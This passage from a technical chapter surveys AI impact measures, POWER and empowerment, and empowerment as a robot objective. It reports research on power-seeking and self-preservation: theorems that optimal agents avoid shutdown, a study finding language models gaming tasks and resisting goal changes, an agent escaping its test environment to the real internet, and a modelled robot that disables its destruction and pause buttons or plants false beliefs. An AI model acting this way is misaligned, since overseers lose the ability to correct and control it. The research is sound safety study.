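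Attainable utility preservation has worked beyond the first grid worlds. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports conservative behaviour in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live and die by fixed rules. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans judged impact measures promising for some kinds of side effect but found important challenges unsolved. Krakovna was more doubtful, saying in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values. In an example from the interview, almost anything an agent does will change the weather a year later, which probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but deliberately steering a hurricane into a city should. It is hard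 to explain the difference without referring to what people care about.

### Instrumental convergence and POWER

*Towards a New Impact Measure* suggests that random auxiliary goals work because they all depend on power. Instrumental convergence is a related idea, that agents with different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost anything, so an agent may seek them whatever it ultimately wants. Stephen Omohundro made a version of this argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom did in 2012. Critics, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, replied that the fear that AI will seek power projects human instincts onto machines.

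Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle part of this dispute with mathematics. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measure it with a quantity they write in capitals:

POWER(s,γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here the reward function R gives every state a reward, and V(s) is the most reward an agent could collect from state s onwards. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control. The formula averages over many reward functions, and the factor in front turns the total into a reward per step.

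In their example, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The POWER values below are for γ = 0.9, and the empowerment values follow from counting reachable states.

| What the agent can do | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Only stay where it is | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Stay, or visit a second state and come straight back | 0.588 | 1 bit |
| Stay, or move to a second state and remain there | 2/3 | 1 bit |

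An agent that can only stay where it is gets the same random reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, and the larger of two random rewards averages 2/3. If it cannot remain in the second state, it can collect that state's reward only every other step, so its POWER lies between these values, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). Empowerment is 1 bit in the last two cases, at every horizon, because it depends only on how many states the agent can reach in a given number of steps, not on whether it can stay there.

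Turner and colleagues make three criticisms of empowerment. The choice of horizon is arbitrary, and it does not reflect how much the agent cares about the future. Using a very long horizon does not always solve this. If an agent has to alternate between a hall and one of two rooms, its empowerment from the hall is 1 bit at odd horizons and zero at even ones, so the value does not converge as the horizon grows.

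The third complaint concerns choices that depend on each other. One restaurant might always serve soup with fish and salad with meat, while another lets guests combine any starter with any main course. Both offer two starters and two mains, so empowerment is 1 bit at either course in both restaurants, even though only the second can serve soup with meat. If a guest's liking for each dish is a random number between 0 and 1, the best available meal has an average total of 1.23 in the first restaurant and 1.33 in the second.

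Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment can be fixed, perhaps by counting whole histories instead of single later states. With that change, the first restaurant offers 1 bit and the second offers 2. They still consider POWER a better fit for agents that maximise reward. But POWER is also partly arbitrary, because somebody has to choose which reward functions to average over. If all of them reward only the dead end, for example, the dead end has the most POWER.

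### What the theorems prove

The main results are about optimal behaviour. For example, an agent at a fork can go left to one final state, or right to a choice of two. Three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways, and in four of them the best reward is on the right. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for finite environments with suitable symmetries: for any initial assignment of rewards, most ways of shuffling them among the states make it optimal to keep more options open. Shutdown is usually like the single state on the left, so agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid it.

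The theorems don't show that an action leading to more POWER is always optimal for most reward functions. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Designers also try to choose good rewards rather than shuffling them at random. Turner and colleagues add that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, that the agent sees only part of the world in most real tasks, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner's thesis extends the results to a wide range of other ways of making decisions, but finding out what a particular system has learned to pursue still requires experiments.

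Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested this by putting leading language models in charge of a realistic Linux system. They looked for self-preservation, growing autonomy, acquisition of resources, changes to the environment and concealment. After correcting for errors in the automated judging, they estimated power-seeking rates of 0 to about 5 per cent, depending on the model. When they explicitly prompted the models to seek power, the test detected it every time. Gaming the task and resisting changes to a goal were more pronounced problems than power-seeking.

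### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

A test like SysAdmin needs a list of suspicious behaviours in advance. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, propose a measure that needs no such list. They estimate how much information an agent's actions provide about what happens later, using only records of the agent's observations and actions.

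Their program, EELMA, converts the text into lists of numbers so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. It then learns to pick the real later observation out of a set that includes observations from other runs, once with the agent's action as a clue and once without. Its estimate of empowerment is higher when the action helps more.

Song and colleagues tested their estimates in two simple games where they could also calculate the true values. Ranking situations by the estimates gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the true values, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Results were less consistent when the researchers randomly reworded the observations. For the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the main comparison shows only a small error, but an appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits against a true value of 0.295 bits.

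The experiment most relevant to safety involved a website's administration panel. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had to find a username and password on another page and log in, and it succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the negative value is an estimation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. EELMA had no prior information that logging in mattered, and Song and colleagues suggest using such scores as a first screen for agents that gain more access than intended. The scores can help detect new access, but they don't measure whether the agent should have it. In this experiment the agent was doing what its users wanted, since the standard instructions for these agents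 include the address of the password page.

Other results show what can distort the score. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented many invalid commands and received many different error messages, which made them look more empowered than a larger model. This resembles Amodei and colleagues' example of the person taking notes, since the actions left varied traces but achieved nothing. On a copy of Reddit, an agent running on the Qwen2.5-32B model left the test environment for the real internet in 43 of 106 runs. This raised its score, although it did badly at its tasks. Song and colleagues treat this as a case where empowerment failed to predict success, but a safety monitor should notice an agent leaving its test environment. A monitor using only the score could not have identified this agent, because two other models that mostly stayed inside scored about the same.

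Unlike the chapter's measure, EELMA's score, which Song and colleagues call "effective empowerment", depends on what the agent does. The score suits their main purpose of measuring capability, and on three of four test websites it rose and fell with the agents' success. As a warning sign, however, it can miss power that an agent holds but does not use. An agent that obtained administrator access and then repeated one harmless command would have an effective empowerment of zero.

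## Making human empowerment an AI's objective

An AI can also maximise human empowerment, which is the same measure applied to a person instead of the AI. It scores each of its actions by what the person could do afterwards. This is attractive because the AI doesn't have to know what the person wants. For example, someone who might want to enter any of several rooms is better off with all the doors unlocked, and a robot can work that out without asking which room.

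### A substitute for the Three Laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, start from the three laws in Isaac Asimov's stories. Under these laws, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. A robot would have to interpret these laws, and even courts argue about what "harm" means. Salge and Polani therefore replace each law with a channel capacity.

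| Quantity | Channel from | Channel to | Stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Person's actions | Person's sensors | First Law (protect people) |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Person's actions | Robot's sensors | Second Law (obey) |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's actions | Robot's sensors | Third Law (protect itself) |

In one of their simulations, a laser bars a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. When the person is near the beam, human empowerment is highest if the robot blocks the laser, because the person can then walk past. Human empowerment is low if the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. The robot needs information that people can't cross the beam, but it needs no rule about protecting them.

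Human empowerment gives a robot little reason to stay within reach of the person, and robot empowerment can drive it away, because unpredictable people reduce its control. Transfer empowerment is meant to keep the robot where the person can affect it. A robot that copies a person's movements scores well, since each movement then affects the robot's position. Any other consistent response would score just as well, and Salge and Polani expect people to learn the responses and use them as gestures. A high score doesn't require obedience, because a robot that always went left when someone waved it to the right could still get the highest score.

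Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues tried similar quantities in 2016 on a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game. As Salge and Polani describe it, the companion kept out of the player's way, killed enemies that were about to shoot the player, and followed the player through narrow corridors it would otherwise have avoided. When enemies threatened both of them, it saved itself first and then the player, who had health to spare. It also avoided the player's line of fire, because it assumed the player was equally likely to take any action, including shooting it. It became less inclined to flee once the researchers had it assume the player would never kill it.

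The companion maximised a weighted sum of the quantities, but it isn't clear how to choose the weights. Ranking the quantities strictly, with human empowerment first, doesn't work, because almost any action changes human empowerment a little and the robot would never get to the other two. Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot maximising human empowerment alone over a long enough horizon would also look after itself and respond to people, because a broken or unresponsive robot can't keep anyone's empowerment high. With a short horizon, a law against pollution counts only as a loss of freedom.

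### Assistants and bystanders

Later researchers used rougher estimates that are easier to compute. Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed human empowerment in 2020 as an extra reward for an assistant, but they implemented a proxy based on how varied the reachable final states are, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out. Vivek Myers and colleagues scaled the idea up in 2024 with neural networks that estimate how much a person's actions influence future states, again without inferring what the person wants.

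Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues also used the variety of reachable states. In their grid world, an assistant opened a door for another agent, the leader, and moved aside to let it through a tunnel to a reward the assistant knew nothing about. With a shorter horizon, the assistant blocked the tunnel instead, because an agent inside a tunnel can reach few states in a few steps. An assistant with this objective can therefore be paternalistic simply because it looks too few steps ahead.

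An assistant that maximises one person's empowerment can also reduce a bystander's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which it measurably did so in 27 to 56 per cent of randomly generated environments. This stems from a problem Salge and Polani had noticed between a person and a robot. If one of them fully controls something they share, the other has no control over it.

### Could empowerment stand in for human values?

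Salge and Polani intended their quantities as secondary guidelines for a robot that already has a job. A bolder argument makes human empowerment the main objective of a very capable AI. Its first premise is that instrumental convergence holds for people too, whatever their long-term goals. The second is that even a rough estimate of empowerment is useful to an AI, and the third is that any very capable AI will learn models of itself and of others. According to the argument, a selfish AI would predict the future, identify itself in that prediction and maximise its own empowerment. To make it helpful, designers would only have to make it use the same methods to maximise people's empowerment instead.

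Supporters also draw on the chapter's hypothesis that organisms behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. If evolution gave people curiosity, ambition and a love of games because these tend to increase empowerment, an AI that maximises human empowerment serves much of what people value. But even if the hypothesis is right, it only explains where these drives came from. People want fun for its own sake, and an AI that treated fun as a means to empowerment could drop it if it found a better one.

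Another objection is that people usually want power in order to use it, and using it often leaves them with less. Someone who spends their savings on a long holiday has fewer options afterwards. An AI with a long horizon would favor its owner continuing to save, and might even try to make the owner prefer saving. Supporters accept the first point and suggest matching the AI's horizon to people's own, or letting learned human values govern the short term. The second suggestion gives up part of the original appeal, since the AI would have to learn human values. Supporters also reply that a very capable AI could more easily produce the wealth itself than change its owner. That may be true, but it is a guess, and nothing in the objective rules out changing people when that is easier.

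People sometimes want less power, too. Few would want to be able to destroy a city with a typo, and many want others to have a say. As supporters of the argument concede, testing would not easily reveal whether designers had given the AI the right objective, because a selfish AI and a helpful one would both begin by gathering knowledge and resources.

The measure itself also has a problem. Imagine a person at a keyboard connected to a machine that encrypts every keystroke and uses the result to decide the future of the universe. Each sequence of keys leads to a different future, so the person's empowerment is enormous, but they have no way to choose one they would like.

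### Nine bits of useless control

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues turn this kind of worry into theorems. They compare empowerment with goal attainment, the probability that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. Between the two they place goal revelation, which is how many bits an observer would learn, from what happens, about which goal the person was pursuing. For a set of equally likely goals that exclude one another, they prove that

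floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information the person's actions convey ≤ empowerment.

The first inequality holds because an observer can guess that people wanted what they got. If people usually reach their goals, this guess is usually right, so the outcomes must reveal a good deal about those goals. The second holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The third follows from the definition of empowerment as the most information that any way of acting could convey. High attainment therefore guarantees a certain amount of revelation and empowerment, but people can have high empowerment without attaining their goals.

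In their example, a person has three steps and wants to reach one of four goals. A robot can offer either of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals, and the person can't reach any goal while it is active. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave the board alone, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories. The second interface lets the person go straight to any of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or never go, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories.

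| | Switchboard | Working interface |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | log₂ 512 = 9 bits | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal attainment | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximised human empowerment would offer the switchboard. These figures count whole histories, but n-step empowerment counts only final states. The switches then have 64 possible arrangements (6 bits) against five positions (2.32 bits), so the switchboard still gives more empowerment. More switches or more steps widen the gap. Real environments contain many differences that, like these switches, don't matter to people, who care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust lies.

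Maximising goal revelation would not be safe either. Suppose an interface delivers whichever of two goals the person pursues 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Revelation is then 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface so that each goal produces the other's outcome, revelation is still 0.9 bits for an observer who knows about the rewiring, but the person never gets what they want. The proof relies on the person acting as before. Anyone who noticed such a simple swap would press the other button, so the result matters most when the wiring is too complicated to learn, as with the encrypting machine. The switchboard is worse in this respect, because the person could not reach the goals however much they learned.

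These are constructed cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions with random effects on five outcomes, all of which counted as goals. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state 57.8 per cent of the time. Two unrelated scores would agree only 2 per cent of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. On average, the state with the most goal revelation also ranked above 98 per cent of states on empowerment. Empowerment looks like a fair proxy here, but these environments had neither irrelevant switches nor scrambled wiring, the two things that make it fail.

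Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also suggest a way to monitor systems already in use. If p is how often users reach the goal they are pursuing, and q is how often they would satisfy a goal by chance, then goal revelation is at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1−p) log₂((1−p)/(1−q)).

With four equally likely goals, of which each session satisfies one on average, q is 0.25. A success rate of 90 per cent then guarantees at least 1.37 bits, while a rate of 50 per cent guarantees only 0.21 bits. A fall in this bound could be a sign that users are losing control. But the bound rises again when the success rate drops below chance, reaching 0.42 bits if users never get what they want, so a monitor has to track the success rate, p, as well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this score because the system could learn to distort it.

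### Counting the goals a person can reach

If attainment is what matters, an AI could maximise that directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an objective of this kind, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised version from axioms. Like POWER, their measure covers many possible goals, but it describes a person and allows for the person's mistakes. In the 2026 version, a person's power is

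I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals g, and C(g) is goal attainment, with goals reached later counting for less. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and the suggested value is 2. Someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can reach any of four goals, but each only half the time, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, so reliability counts for a lot.

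To combine people, the robot calculates

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over everyone and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person alone contributes 1, so P falls however much power the other person gains. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in 2025 for this reason.

The protection is weaker when several people benefit. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If the robot reduces one of them to zero and raises the other two to 3 bits, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. The 2026 paper shows that ξ must be at least log₂(k + 1) to protect a person's last bit against gains to k others who also have 1 bit. For eight billion others, ξ must be at least about 33, and the robot would then attend almost only to the least powerful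 people.

The robot adds up P over future times, giving later times less weight, and maximises the total "softly", meaning it usually takes the highest-scoring actions but sometimes takes others. This should limit the damage if the score leaves out something important.

### What the robot would do

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from most of the grid. Every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The result shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but not that it does better than empowerment, since Franzmeyer's assistant also learned to open a door and step aside.

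Heitzig and Potham's mathematical analysis of toy models shows the differences. A robot maximising empowerment never asks for confirmation, because channel capacity does not account for human error, whereas a robot maximising their objective sometimes does. If a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay reduces goal attainment by 1 per cent, the person's goal attainment is 0.891 when the robot obeys at once, 0.964 when it asks once and 0.958 when it asks twice. Their robot therefore asks once, although the 2025 paper gave the answer as twice for the same settings. It also commits in advance to how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better if they know what each command will do.

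Heitzig and Potham's robot also limits how many options it offers, whereas an empowerment maximiser would keep adding them. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. At β = 3, the person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option, and with ζ = 2 the robot would offer 19. Heitzig and Potham say that this avoids overwhelming people, but a person would pick the right option only 53 per cent of the time from 19, compared with 83 per cent from five. By the formula, 19 is still the best number because the additional goals make up for the lower reliability.

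More worryingly, in most of the cases analysed, the robot leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help. It also disables the pause button if it expects people to press it too often or thinks its help is very valuable. In one calculation, a person had 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without, and the robot left the pause button working only if it estimated the chance of a press at each opportunity to be below about one in eleven.

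Heitzig and Potham note that the robot resists being paused only when doing so increases human power by the robot's own measure, and they consider it unclear whether this is undesirable. But the robot relies on its own estimate of how useful it is. If that estimate is too high, the robot is more likely to disable its pause button, and people need the button most when the estimate is wrong.

They list other doubtful incentives. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. It might also gain more power than it gives, for instance by doing research that only it can understand.

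### Who writes the list of goals

The attainment measure favors the working interface over the switchboard only because nobody listed the switch positions as goals. If every arrangement of the switches counted as a goal, the switchboard would offer 64 reachable goals and the interface five, the same numbers that made empowerment favor the switchboard. Whoever writes the list of goals therefore decides much of what the robot will protect. Dividing one kind of goal more finely than another gives it more weight, even if nobody cares about the distinctions.

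Heitzig and Potham consider making every possible state of the world a goal, so that the designer does not have to make this decision. That removes one source of manipulation, but the problem with the switches returns. A robot that helps to build its own list of goals could also choose ones that are easy to satisfy, and Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" in its model of the world and of human behaviour. They call for independent attempts to break the approach and for tests with real people. In their 2026 comparison, Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and Tomáš Gavenčiak do not claim that any of the three measures would be a safe objective by itself.

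Heitzig and Potham also suggest weighting each goal by how likely people are to hold it, and updating the weights as the robot observes people. Switch positions would then get little weight, because hardly anyone wants a particular arrangement of switches. But the robot would have to learn what people want, which human empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.
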